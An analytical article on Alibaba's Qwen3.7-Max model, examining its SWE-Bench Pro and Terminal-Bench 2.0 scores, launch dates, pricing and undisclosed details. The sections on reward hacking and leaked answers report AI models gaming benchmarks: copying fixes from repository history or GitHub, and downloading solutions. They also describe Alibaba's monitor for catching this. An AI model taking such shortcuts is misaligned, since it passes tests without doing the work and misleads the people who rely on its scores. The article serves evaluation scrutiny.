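# Qwen3.7-Max: agentic coding benchmark results, context length and pricing

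## What Alibaba launched in May 2026

Qwen3.7-Max is a large language model that the Chinese technology company Alibaba launched in May 2026 for long tasks that involve using tools, especially programming. Alibaba sells access through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model on remote servers. The model is closed-weight, meaning Alibaba has not published the numbers it learned in training, so outsiders cannot run their own copy.

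Alibaba Cloud reported in its launch post, *Qwen3.7*, that Qwen3.7-Max scored 60.6 on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests whether a model can change a real code repository so that hidden tests pass. The company also reported 69.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether a model can complete tasks in a command-line environment. It offered a context window of a million tokens, and one report put the price at about one-sixth that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. All four of these headline figures depend on further conditions.

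### The Max line

The Qwen family (Tongyi Qianwen in Chinese) dates from 2023, according to Alibaba's cloud-computing arm (Alibaba Cloud, 2026). Most Qwen models are open-weight, so anyone can download them, but the Max models were the exception for a long time.

Max is the top of Alibaba's three tiers of general text models. Alibaba Cloud's *Model lifecycle and updates* (2026) describes Flash as the fastest and cheapest tier, for simple jobs, and places Plus between Flash and Max in ability, cost and speed. Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, had 1 trillion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens of text, according to *Alibaba expands Qwen3 family with 1 trillion-parameter Max*. Alibaba already aimed that release at programming and tool use. In January 2026 it added web search and a code interpreter, which the model could use while reasoning.

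By then Alibaba was also starting to close lower-tier models. According to The Decoder's *Alibaba's latest AI model ran autonomously for 35 hours to optimize code*, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, from February 2026, was the last open flagship before Qwen3.7-Max. Alibaba offered the next Plus model, Qwen3.6-Plus, only through its API, and in April it openly released only two smaller Qwen3.6 models.

### One bug, five requests

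Models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and providers bill by the token. A small example with invented numbers shows what this means for programming.

A model cannot run anything by itself. It relies on a harness, the software that gives it tools and returns the results (some sources say "scaffold"). Suppose a shop owner asks a model to fix a billing program that applies a discount twice. The first request describes the bug and lists the available commands, using 3,000 tokens in all. The model writes a command, and the harness runs the shop's tests and adds the failure message to the conversation.

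The second request is 4,000 tokens long because the model keeps nothing between requests, so the harness has to send everything again. The model then writes a command to open the pricing file, which is long and brings the third request to 9,000 tokens. The model edits the file and the harness reruns the tests, which show that the edit removed the double discount but broke refunds. The fourth request includes these results and is 10,000 tokens long, and the model responds with a better edit. The fifth request, at 10,500 tokens, includes the results showing that every test passes, and the model writes a closing message.

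In agentic coding, a model works on a programming task in a loop, reading files, running commands, checking the results and trying again. A coding benchmark runs a model on many such tasks and measures the share that end with the tests passing.

The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account in one request. The longest request here would fill about 1% of a million-token window. The bill grows much faster than the window fills because repeated text is billed again with each request. The five requests total 36,500 input tokens, of which 26,000 repeat text from an earlier request. Many providers store such text and charge a lower "cached input" rate when a customer reuses it. The list price, which is the standard published price per million tokens, doesn't include that discount, promotions or batch rates. Two models with the same list price can therefore cost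 quite different amounts on the same bug. The same model can also cost quite different amounts in two harnesses if one takes ten requests and the other takes five.

Real jobs also fill the context window faster than this example. Many models write pages of reasoning before each command, and for agentic work Alibaba Cloud recommends a setting that keeps the reasoning from all earlier turns.

The harness affects scores as well as costs. A harness that cuts off a long error message, or gives up after an hour, can make a model fail a task it would otherwise complete. On QwenClawBench, a benchmark from the Qwen team, Qwen3.7-Max scored from 64.3 to 70.7 across three harnesses, according to an Alibaba chart reported by The Decoder. Alibaba presents this as consistency, and on a second in-house benchmark the spread was only 2.3 points. But 6.4 points is large compared with the gaps between leading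 models. On SWE-bench Verified, an older relative of SWE-Bench Pro, Alibaba lists Qwen3.7-Max at 80.4, DeepSeek V4 Pro Max at 80.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 Max at 80.8.

Alibaba itself measured both headline coding scores and every other result in the launch post, and four of the benchmarks come from its Qwen team. Self-reporting is normal in the industry and does not make a number false, but it means that Alibaba chose the harness, the time limits and the rival models in the table. The Claude model in that table is Opus 4.6, while the price comparison uses Opus 4.7.

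### From preview to open API

On 14 May, before Alibaba announced Qwen3.7-Max, Qwen3.7-Max-Preview and Qwen3.7-Plus-Preview appeared on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports that no press release accompanied them and that the Max preview ranked thirteenth on the text leaderboard with 1,475 points.

That ranking is a poor guide to the product Alibaba went on to sell. Alibaba Cloud's *qwen3.7-max* documentation describes the preview as tuned mainly for conversation, including answering questions, following instructions and creative writing. It also lists three further snapshots, which are frozen versions that customers can request by date, from 17 May, 20 May and 8 June. The 17 May snapshot works only in reasoning mode. The 8 June snapshot added support for images and video, while earlier versions handled only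 text. Customers who request "qwen3.7-max" without a date get the 20 May version.

Alibaba (2026) formally launched the model on Wednesday 20 May at the Alibaba Cloud Summit in Hangzhou, where it also presented a new AI chip, the Zhenwu M890, and a server that holds 128 AI accelerators. Its main example of the model's abilities was an internal test in which Qwen3.7-Max worked for about 35 hours without human help on a piece of low-level code for that chip. The model made 1,158 tool calls and, by Alibaba's measurement, produced code that ran ten times as fast as the reference version.

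Sources give three different dates for when customers could start using the model. Digital Applied reports that Alibaba made it available on 19 May, the day before the summit, in Model Studio, its platform for selling access to models, and that the hosting company Together AI listed it on 18 May. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.7 Max*, a page from a company that tests and compares models, also gives 19 May as the release date. Others give 20 May, the day of the summit.

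Alibaba's own statements fit neither date. Its launch post described the API as "coming soon". Its press release for the summit, *Alibaba Announces Comprehensive Full Stack AI Upgrade for the Agentic Era* (the dateline misprints the year as 2025), also promised access through Model Studio soon. TechNode's *Alibaba introduces Qwen3.7-Max as next-gen AI agent model* (2026) and CnTechPost's *Alibaba releases Qwen3.7-Max agent model to tackle complex AI workflows* likewise reported that API access was still to come.

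On 21 May, the Qwen team's official X account announced, "API's up on Alibaba Model Studio." OpenRouter (2026), a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, announced the same day that the model was live on its service. The catalogue entry in ModelSmarter's *Qwen3.7-Max*, which copies details from Alibaba's pages, also lists the date as 21 May.

The best date for the launch is 20 May, and the best date for the opening of the API is 21 May. Alibaba may have activated the API without an announcement on 19 May, since companies often switch a service on before they advertise it, and press releases can be out of date by the time they are approved. But the name "qwen3.7-max" now points to a snapshot from 20 May. Anyone who used a Qwen3.7-Max on 18 or 19 May was probably using the preview or the 17 May snapshot, which would also explain the earlier dates.

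Qwen3.7-Max entered one of its first outside rankings on 25 May, placing fourth with 1,541 points on Code Arena, Arena's leaderboard for agentic web development. Build Fast with AI's *Qwen3.7-Max vs Claude, GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6* (2026) identifies the ranked version as the 17 May snapshot. The model also scored 56.6 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* ranks it fifth or seventh in the world on that index, depending on which reasoning settings of rival models one counts.

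Alibaba Cloud advertised the fifth place on 26 May at a conference in Singapore, where it also announced that the model was "now available" on Model Studio in the Singapore region. The announcement most likely repeated earlier news rather than marking the opening date, since the link in Qwen's post of 21 May already led to the Singapore console.

### What Alibaba did not disclose

Alibaba published dozens of scores for Qwen3.7-Max but very little about the model itself. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* lists the parameter count, architecture, and training data and methods as undisclosed. Leaving out the parameter count is a little odd, because Alibaba gave a figure for Qwen3-Max and later for the next Max model.

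A model's size and architecture largely determine what it costs to run. Without those details, nobody outside Alibaba can tell whether a low price reflects an efficient model or a company willing to earn little on each request. Alibaba Cloud also wrote that the benchmarks in its evaluation used environments the model had never encountered in training. That may well be true, but readers can't check it without information about the training data.

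Alibaba outlined its training methods. It trained the model partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. Alibaba split each exercise into three parts that it could recombine freely: the task, the harness, and a verifier that decides whether the attempt succeeded. For example, the double-discount bug might appear in both Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, and its rival OpenClaw, with a different verifier each time. A trick that works in only one of these set-ups earns little reward overall, so the model should learn to fix the bug. The outline doesn't include how many tasks there were, where they came from or how long the training ran, but Alibaba promised more detail in a technical report.

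A model trained with rewards sometimes finds a way to collect them without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Alibaba reports in its post that it used Qwen3.7-Max to look for such cases in its software-engineering training, and that the system flagged 1,618 of them over more than 80 hours. They included attempts to fetch the correct answers from GitHub, the public code-hosting site. The Decoder, reading Alibaba's chart, puts the number of recorded attempts under review at 13,952. Alibaba reasonably presents this as a monitoring success, but benchmarks built on public repositories are open to the same shortcut, so interpreting a coding score requires knowing how the tester blocks or detects it.

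### The successors

Qwen3.7-Max was Alibaba's newest Max model for about eleven weeks. Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported that Alibaba unveiled Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August 2026, with 2.4 trillion parameters and again a context window of up to a million tokens. On 12 August the Qwen team published the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, its first such release for a Max-class model. Qwen3.7-Max stayed closed, and Qwen's dated list of open releases on GitHub goes from Qwen3.6 in April straight to Qwen3.8 in August. Anyone who wants to repeat the May tests therefore needs Alibaba to keep the old version online.

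Qwen4-Max came next, in a limited preview on 11 November and a general release on 16 November. According to TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026), it too has 2.4 trillion parameters, and Alibaba plans to release smaller Qwen4 models openly.

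## Alibaba's SWE-Bench Pro result

Alibaba reported that Qwen3.7-Max solved 60.6% of the tasks on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 57.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The benchmark's public part has 731 tasks. If Alibaba used all of them, Qwen3.7-Max solved 443 and Claude solved 419, a lead of 24 tasks. How meaningful that lead is depends on how solutions are graded and on what Alibaba changed before running the benchmark.

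### How Scale AI built the benchmark

The data company Scale AI released SWE-Bench Pro in September 2025, when top models were already solving more than 70% of an older test, SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,865 tasks from 41 code repositories. Anyone can download the public part, which has 731 tasks from 11 open-source repositories. A held-out part has 858 tasks from 12 other open-source repositories. Scale AI keeps this part private so that it can check later whether developers have tuned their models to the public tasks. The remaining 276 tasks, the commercial part, come from 18 codebases that Scale AI bought from startups. Scale AI publishes models' scores on these tasks but not the code.

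The team built each task from two consecutive commits (saved versions of the code) in a repository's history, where the later one fixed a bug or added a feature. The earlier version became the starting point. The team separated the programmers' test edits from the rest of the change, which it kept as a reference solution, the "gold patch". It excluded trivial edits. The gold patches average 107 lines across about four files, whereas 161 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified need a change of only one or two lines.

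A model trained on the gold patch could reproduce it instead of solving the task, a problem researchers call contamination. To guard against this in the open-source parts, Scale AI chose only repositories with "copyleft" licences such as the GPL, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code too. It reasoned that AI companies would keep such code out of their training data. But anyone can copy the code from GitHub, so this protection depends on those companies being cautious about the licences.

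The commercial code comes from startups and was never public, so models are less likely to have trained on it. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% of the public tasks and 17.8% of the commercial ones. The drop doesn't prove that the model had memorised public fixes, because the commercial code may be harder.

### One task, from issue to verdict

Deng and colleagues print one task in full. It comes from Open Library, the Internet Archive's project to create a web page for every published book. Its import tool, BookWorm, looks up missing book details on Amazon and in the ISBNdb database, but often misses details when a book has only a 13-digit ISBN. The task is to add Google Books as a fallback.

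Along with the issue, the model gets a list of requirements written by people. For instance, if Google Books returns more than one match for an ISBN, the code must log a warning and skip the book. The writers also listed the functions that the solution must contain, such as "fetch_google_book", and the file where each belongs. The tests call those functions by name, so an otherwise correct solution that used another name would fail. Deng and colleagues found that GPT-5's success rate fell from 25.9% to 8.4% when it was given only the issue.

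The model starts in a container, a sealed environment that holds the old version of Open Library and everything needed to run it. It can read files, edit them and run any checks. When it stops, the grader runs tests from the real commit, which the model has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should now pass, such as one that feeds in a Google Books record with no author. Others passed on the old code and must still pass, which catches fixes that break something else.

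Each task is scored pass or fail, so a patch that handles everything except the case of two matching books scores zero, the same as an empty patch.

### Alibaba's run

Alibaba Cloud used an internal harness that gave the model a shell for running commands and a tool for editing files. It set the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is, to 1.0. At that setting, the model picks tokens in proportion to the probabilities it has calculated. Alibaba Cloud also set top-p to 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens. Because the choice is still partly random, the same model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

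Alibaba does not say how many runs produced the 60.6, though it says it averaged five for Terminal-Bench 2.0. It also gives no time limit or maximum number of steps for SWE-Bench Pro. It capped the context window at 200,000 tokens, a fifth of the advertised one million, so the score is not evidence that the model can use the full window.

Using one harness for every model is mostly fair, but a harness can suit some models better than others. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that GPT models scored higher in OpenAI's own Codex harness than in a plain command-line one, by about 4 points for GPT-5.4 and up to 25 for GPT-5. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) later found mostly smaller differences when they ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on a repaired version of the benchmark. Two models' scores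 changed by less than 2 points and the third's by 7.5.

Alibaba's harness could therefore have had no effect on Claude's score, or it could have lowered it by more than the 3.3-point gap. Alibaba has not said whether it trained Qwen3.7-Max in that harness. If it did, Qwen3.7-Max had an advantage over Claude.

### The refined task set

According to a footnote to its results table, Alibaba Cloud corrected "problematic tasks" in SWE-Bench Pro and ran all the baselines (the rival models in the table) on the refined version, which affects how the score should be interpreted.

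Alibaba Cloud's April 2026 launch post for Qwen3.6-Plus already carried almost the same footnote. In its notes on the small open model Qwen3.6-27B, Qwen specifies that the corrected tasks were in the public set. The May run almost certainly started from the 731 public tasks too.

It is less clear whether the refined set has exactly 731 tasks. In the Qwen3.6-27B comparison, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 57.1 on this set. A single run over 731 tasks can't produce that score, because 417 passes round to 57.0 and 418 to 57.2. Alibaba may have averaged several runs, removed a few tasks or rounded down.

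The refined set is a better test where it fixes tasks that reject correct answers, because results on those tasks are noise. Alibaba also reran the rival models, so its table compares them on the same basis, unlike the many launch tables that copy competitors' numbers from their own announcements.

Readers cannot compare Alibaba's 60.6 for Qwen3.7-Max with scores on the original tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 51.9 on Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, 53.4 in Anthropic's own report, 56.7 in the CAIS run and 57.3 in Alibaba's table. Comparing Qwen's score from Alibaba with Claude's from Scale would therefore give Qwen a lead of 8.7 points, instead of the 3.3 in Alibaba's table. Scores for the older Opus 4.5 range from 45.9 at Scale to 57.1 at Alibaba.

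Alibaba's figure for Opus 4.6 is the highest of the four, so it did not give Claude an unusually low score. However, Opus 4.6 beats Opus 4.5 by only 0.2 points across Alibaba's two tables, which is a little odd because it leads by 5.3 points in CAIS's results and by 6 on Scale's leaderboard. This could be chance, or Alibaba could have changed the refined set between April and May. Something in Alibaba's harness could also have held Opus 4.6 back, which would account for much of Qwen's lead.

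Alibaba does not appear to have published the refined tasks, though doing so would settle much of this. Neither launch post links to them or gives the number of tasks corrected. The April post does link to a cleaned-up version of another benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, so Alibaba has no general objection to sharing such work.

It would also help to know how Alibaba found the problematic tasks, because a developer tends to notice faulty tests when its own model fails them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 tasks wrongly reject good answers, 20 of them from Qwen and 20 from Claude. A team that reads only Qwen's failures will fix the first 20 tasks and leave the rest broken. Every model would then face the same tasks, but the repairs would give Qwen up to 20 extra passes, nearly the size of the reported lead. Alibaba may well have avoided this by screening with several models, but it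 hasn't said whether it did.

### How many tasks were faulty

Alibaba was right that SWE-Bench Pro needed repair. Four audits in 2026 found serious faults, though they disagree on how many.

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared in February, the day after OpenAI recommended the benchmark. Its author used Claude to help check 100 random tasks and found many tests too lenient. One task is to let people register on a forum with an invitation and no email address, but the tests always supply an email address, so a model could pass without adding the requested feature. The author also found a task whose tests reject correct code. The original programmers had written an "is not one of" check that behaved exactly like "is one of", and the tests carried over into the benchmark pass only if the code repeats that mistake. A commenter who audited the whole set estimated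 that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

In May, Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark called DeepSWE, compared the SWE-Bench Pro grader's verdicts with those of an AI judge on 30 random tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, the grader rejected 24% of correct solutions and accepted 8.5% of wrong ones, compared with 1.1% and 0.3% for DeepSWE. These numbers are rough because the sample was small and Datacurve had a product to promote.

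OpenAI's larger audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, used an automated filter that flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of those broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark in July. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example from Open Library in which the instructions call for a single space but the hidden test expects two.

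A model can still pass a task that is counted as broken. According to OpenAI, the best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks were broken, the model with that score passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or prior knowledge of the answer.

In October, Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and Reflection AI, went further than OpenAI in faulting the benchmark. Their criticism is harder to attribute to self-interest, because Scale AI had every reason to defend its own benchmark, while OpenAI's models were no longer winning on it. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, so 480 (66%) needed some intervention. That percentage somewhat overstates the trouble, because just over half of the 480 had problems in the grading set-up, such as a script that ran an entire repository's tests and then timed out or ran out of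 memory. The largest group of faults in the tasks themselves was 141 cases where hidden tests required something that the instructions never mentioned.

Repairing the benchmark makes a big difference to scores. Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the 642 tasks that remain in SWE-Bench Pro V2. None of the 11 systems in the main results is a Qwen model, so Alibaba's score of 60.6 cannot be converted into a V2 score.

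Grading errors affect both sides of Alibaba's comparison, and on the whole they shrink a real gap rather than create a false one. If Datacurve's error rates held for every task, a model that truly solved 77% would score about 61%, and one that truly solved 72% would score about 57%, so a real lead of 5 points would be measured as 3.3. Alibaba's corrections will have reduced this effect, but nobody can tell by how much without the refined set.

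### Looking up the answer

Leaked answers are a worse problem for a comparison, because they help only the models that go looking for them.

The containers for SWE-Bench Pro originally included each repository's full history, including the commit with the fix. A model could use a standard command to list past and future commits, then find the fix and copy it. According to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026), Datacurve found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did this in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, while most models did not. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, the model-testing company, dropped the benchmark from its coding index in mid-June for this reason.

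Removing the history isn't enough if the model can still reach the internet, because the same fixes are on GitHub. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model, which they do not name, had copied the reference solution word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 amount to almost 16% of the benchmark, nearly five times Qwen3.7-Max's lead over Claude. The model may have failed a few of them by chance on the second attempt. But the paper also cites a separate repair project, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in which blocking the leaks turned 186 of one model's passes into failures and only 15 failures into passes.

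Alibaba knew about this kind of shortcut, because its monitor flagged 1,618 cases of reward hacking in training, some of which involved trying to get answers from GitHub. If each case is a separate attempt, the cases make up about 12% of the attempts under review. Alibaba Cloud says Qwen3.7-Max, acting as the monitor, also wrote 13 new detection rules. The chart reproduced by The Decoder includes rules to detect copying outside source files, searching a code-review system called Gerrit and downloading patches directly from their web addresses.

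Detected cases rose as Alibaba added rules, so the early rules missed some cheating, and the final thirteen may too. Alibaba calls the flagging accurate but gives no false-positive rate. The count also describes behaviour in training, where the developer can withhold the reward when it catches a cheat. Successful monitoring would make the finished model less inclined to cheat, but Alibaba has not published how often that model still tries.

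Alibaba describes no safeguard against the model looking up answers in its SWE-Bench Pro run, though it describes safeguards for two other tests in the same notes. For NL2Repo, which tests building whole repositories, it disabled commands that would download the target repository. For KernelBench L3, which tests writing fast code for graphics chips, it limited internet access to one codebase and some official documentation, and used GPT-5.4 to look for cheating. For SWE-Bench Pro, it mentions neither the repository history nor network access, and the harness included a shell, which is enough for a model to read that history.

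Alibaba may have blocked these routes without mentioning it in its short footnote. Its "corrected" tasks could include cleaned histories, and a user had reported the leak on the benchmark's GitHub page in 2025. But readers can't count on a safeguard that Alibaba hasn't described.

It isn't clear which model an unguarded run would have favoured. CAIS hid the repository history, blocked GitHub and still measured 56.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 on the original tasks, so Claude doesn't need leaked answers to score about 57. Its documented habit of using them is therefore weak evidence that its 57.3 is inflated and that Qwen's true lead is larger. Alibaba's post includes no comparable check on Qwen's 60.6.

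### How much of the gap could be chance

Even if a benchmark has no flaws, its scores depend partly on which tasks it happens to include. If the 731 tasks are a random sample from a much larger pool of similar ones, the standard error measures how much a model's score would typically vary from sample to sample. For a share p of n tasks solved, it is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.606 and n = 731, the standard error is about 1.8 percentage points for Qwen3.7-Max, and Claude's is almost the same.

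Scale AI's own margins are consistent with this. The Scale Labs leaderboard gives most scores in this range a margin of about ±3.6 points. According to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* project page, such margins are 95% confidence intervals, which extend about two standard errors each way.

The gap between two scores is less certain than either score because it includes the error in both. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the gap is the square root of 1.8² + 1.8², or about 2.6 points, so Alibaba's 3.3-point gap is about 1.3 standard errors. Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about one time in five. The 95% interval for the gap runs from a Claude lead of 1.7 points to a Qwen lead of 8.3.

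This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. It treats the models as if each had faced its own random set of tasks, but both faced the same ones. Some tasks are easy for both models and some are too hard for both, so only the tasks that one solves and the other fails help show which is better.

Qwen3.7-Max's lead of 24 tasks is the number that only Qwen solved minus the number that only Claude solved. Suppose the models disagreed on 100 tasks, with Qwen solving 62 of them and Claude 38. If each disagreement were a coin toss, the standard error of the difference would be the square root of 100, or 10 tasks, so a lead of 24 would be 2.4 standard errors, which is fairly convincing. If they instead disagreed on 354 tasks, about what independent results would produce, the standard error would be about 19 tasks and the same lead would be 1.3 standard errors.

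The truth is probably somewhere in between. In the harness experiment by Dan and colleagues, differences between tasks explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with under 3% for the choice of model and 0.3% for the harness. If task difficulty made Qwen's and Claude's results correlated to the same degree, the lead would be about 1.6 standard errors. This is a rough estimate, because the experiment used different models and a cleaner, easier version of the test. A proper calculation would require knowing which tasks each model passed, but Alibaba has released only the totals.

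More runs would also help. Averaging five attempts at each task reduces the effect of chance in any single attempt, but it doesn't correct for chance in the choice of tasks, leaked answers, or a harness that suits one model better.

Alibaba used the same harness and settings on SWE-bench Verified, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.8 and Qwen3.7-Max scored 80.4, a difference of two tasks out of 500. The standard error of the gap is about 2.5 points, so the result is a statistical tie. OpenAI had already abandoned the benchmark in February because of faulty tasks and growing contamination (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). Qwen3.7-Max could still be slightly better at the longer tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, fewer of which are trivial, but a lead of 24 tasks on an unpublished set is weak evidence for that.

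## Alibaba's Terminal-Bench 2.0 result

Alibaba reported that Qwen3.7-Max scored 69.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Its table lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 67.9, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 at 66.7 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 65.4. The test has 89 tasks, so Qwen3.7-Max solved an average of 62, about four more than Claude Opus 4.6 and fewer than two more than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

Outsiders can examine this run more closely than the one on SWE-Bench Pro, because Alibaba used a public harness, reported no changes to the tasks and published its time and hardware limits. The main reason to doubt the comparison with Claude is that Alibaba gave Qwen3.7-Max five hours per task, while the Claude score almost certainly comes from a run with the benchmark's own time limits.

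### What a task contains

Stanford University and the Laude Institute lead the Terminal-Bench project. Version 2.0 had nearly 100 contributors, according to Snorkel AI, a data company that supplied some of the tasks. Terminal-Bench is broader than SWE-Bench Pro and covers almost anything people do at a command line, such as compiling code, training a small model or configuring a server. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) counts 16 categories among the 89 tasks, including security, scientific computing and games.

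*Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a task as a timed exam. The task has an instruction in ordinary language, a container with the necessary software and files, and tests that run after the model stops. It also has limits on processor cores, memory and time, and a known correct solution that the maintainers use to check that the task is possible.

The standard harness, Terminus-2, gives the model a single tool. Harbor is the software that runs the benchmark, and its *Terminus-2* documentation describes the tool as an interactive terminal session to which the model sends keystrokes. The model can type commands, scroll through output, use the arrow keys in a menu and open more terminals, but it can't ask a person for help. The harness runs outside the container.

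One task, "bn-fit-modify", involves fitting a Bayesian network, which is a set of variables linked by arrows that show which ones directly influence which, along with the probabilities involved. The model reads the instruction and sends its first keystrokes, then Terminus-2 types them into the terminal and sends back what appears on the screen. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that some models begin by installing the usual Python data science packages and their dependencies. This works if the container has plenty of memory, but a container with too little runs out during the installation, before the model has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

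When the model stops or runs out of time, the grader runs the tests on whatever is in the container. A model that timed out can therefore still pass if it had already finished the work. Buchanan and colleagues found that 11.8% of timed-out attempts passed.

The first version of the benchmark, from May 2025, had 80 tasks. In November, *Introducing Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harbor* (Merrill and Shaw, 2025) reported that models were improving and that some of the old tasks were unreliable. A solution to the "download-youtube" task, for example, could work one day and fail the next because YouTube kept changing its defences against bots. For version 2.0, people checked the tasks with help from language models, and the team also looked for ways to pass the tests without doing the work. Even so, over 50 user reports of faulty tasks were open within months.

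### Alibaba's settings and the benchmark's rules

Alibaba Cloud ran Terminus-2 with a limit of five hours, 12 CPU cores and 24 GB of memory, and averaged the results of five runs. It used the same temperature and top-p as for SWE-Bench Pro and set top-k to 20, which restricts each choice to the 20 most likely tokens. It also added a token at the start of each turn that let the model decide whether to reason at length.

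The context window was 256,000 tokens, about a quarter of the advertised million. When a conversation nears the limit, Terminus-2 by default replaces the middle of it with a summary, so a long attempt can continue without a larger window. Like the SWE-Bench Pro score, this score therefore doesn't show how well the model performs with the full window. Each reply could be up to 80,000 tokens long, a little more than the 65,536 in Alibaba Cloud's sample configuration for customers in the same post.

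Contributors to the benchmark chose the time limit, memory and number of cores for each task based on what they had needed themselves, so there is no single time limit to compare with Alibaba's five hours. In the first version, most tasks had a limit of five minutes. Five hours is probably far more than most tasks in version 2.0 allow, since more than half of the failed attempts in one large study (described below) ran out of time.

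The public leaderboard does not allow such changes. *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (Terminal-Bench, 2025) describes an early case in which OpenBlock Labs gave its agent 30 minutes for every task in version 1.0. That lengthened the limit for 75 tasks, shortened it for three and left two unchanged. The Terminal-Bench team removed the score because extra time may improve an agent's results. OpenBlock reran the test with the correct limits and still came first, so extra time doesn't always explain a high score.

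The Terminal-Bench team counts any change to version 2.0 that gives an agent an advantage as cheating, and lists OpenBlock's time limits as an example. A leaderboard entry with Alibaba's settings would break that rule, so Alibaba's score of 69.7 can't be fairly ranked against the leaderboard's entries. Alibaba didn't cheat in any ordinary sense, because it disclosed the limits and published the score in its own launch post, where the leaderboard's rules don't apply.

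The leaderboard also gives an attempt a zero if the agent found the solution on the internet, which the containers can reach. The team said it would have an AI judge examine every passing attempt after finding, among other problems, that one company's agent had downloaded solutions and copied them into its own notes. Alibaba describes no such check for this run. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) from Poolside, which also builds coding models, reports that agents could take this kind of shortcut on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and three SWE-bench tests, using leaked repository history or web searches.

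A generous time limit is reasonable because under a short one, scores partly reflect how quickly the provider's servers produce tokens, which has little to do with whether the model can do the task. The Terminal-Bench team later adopted a flat eight-hour limit for version 4.0, after which leading models rarely or never ran out of time. But the team also requires testers to rerun every model after any change to the agent's resources. By that rule, a five-hour score is comparable only with other five-hour scores.

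### How much time and hardware change a score

Anthropic tested the effect of hardware in February 2026, after noticing that its own Terminal-Bench 2.0 results differed from the leaderboard's. It ran the same Claude model, harness and tasks under six hardware settings. The strictest gave each container exactly the recommended resources and killed it as soon as it exceeded them, while the loosest had no resource cap.

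Under the strictest setting, 5.8% of attempts failed because of infrastructure errors. With three times the recommended resources, this fell to 2.1%, but the score barely changed (p = 0.40, so chance alone would often produce a difference of that size), apparently because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway.

Going from three times the recommended resources to no cap reduced errors by another 1.6 points and raised the score by almost 4. The extra memory was now helping the model solve tasks, because it could install large packages or run heavy test suites, as in the Bayesian network example. Scores differed by 6 points between the strictest and loosest settings (p < 0.01). In a similar experiment on 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, as expected for tasks that need less memory.

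Alibaba's 12 cores and 24 GB are hard to place on this scale because the recommended amounts vary by task. A limit of 24 GB is close to no cap for a task that needs little memory, but may be only a modest increase for a demanding one. Poolside used more for Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 32 cores and 48 GB, compared with 2 cores and 8 GB for its other coding tests, because it found the tasks more demanding.

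The time limit can affect scores much more than memory does. Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 combinations of model and harness on versions 2.0 and 2.1, then gave some of them up to 32 times the normal time limit. Under the normal limits of version 2.1, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower in Terminus-2 than in OpenAI's own Codex harness. The longer limit closed that gap and reduced the smaller GPT-5.4 mini's gap from 30 points to 5. The models could do many of the tasks in Terminus-2 but were too slow to finish them within the normal limits.

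Alibaba used Terminus-2, the slower harness in these comparisons. The study did not include Qwen3.7-Max, so there is no way to calculate how far its score of 69.7 would fall under the normal time limits. The drop could be negligible if the model usually finishes quickly, or well over ten points if it works as slowly as GPT-5.4 did. Alibaba could resolve this by publishing how long each successful attempt took, which would show how many finished within the benchmark's limits.

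### Did Alibaba rerun its rivals?

The extra time would matter much less if Alibaba had given it to every model. Alibaba says in its notes that it reran all the rivals on SWE-Bench Pro, but doesn't say whether it did so for Terminal-Bench 2.0.

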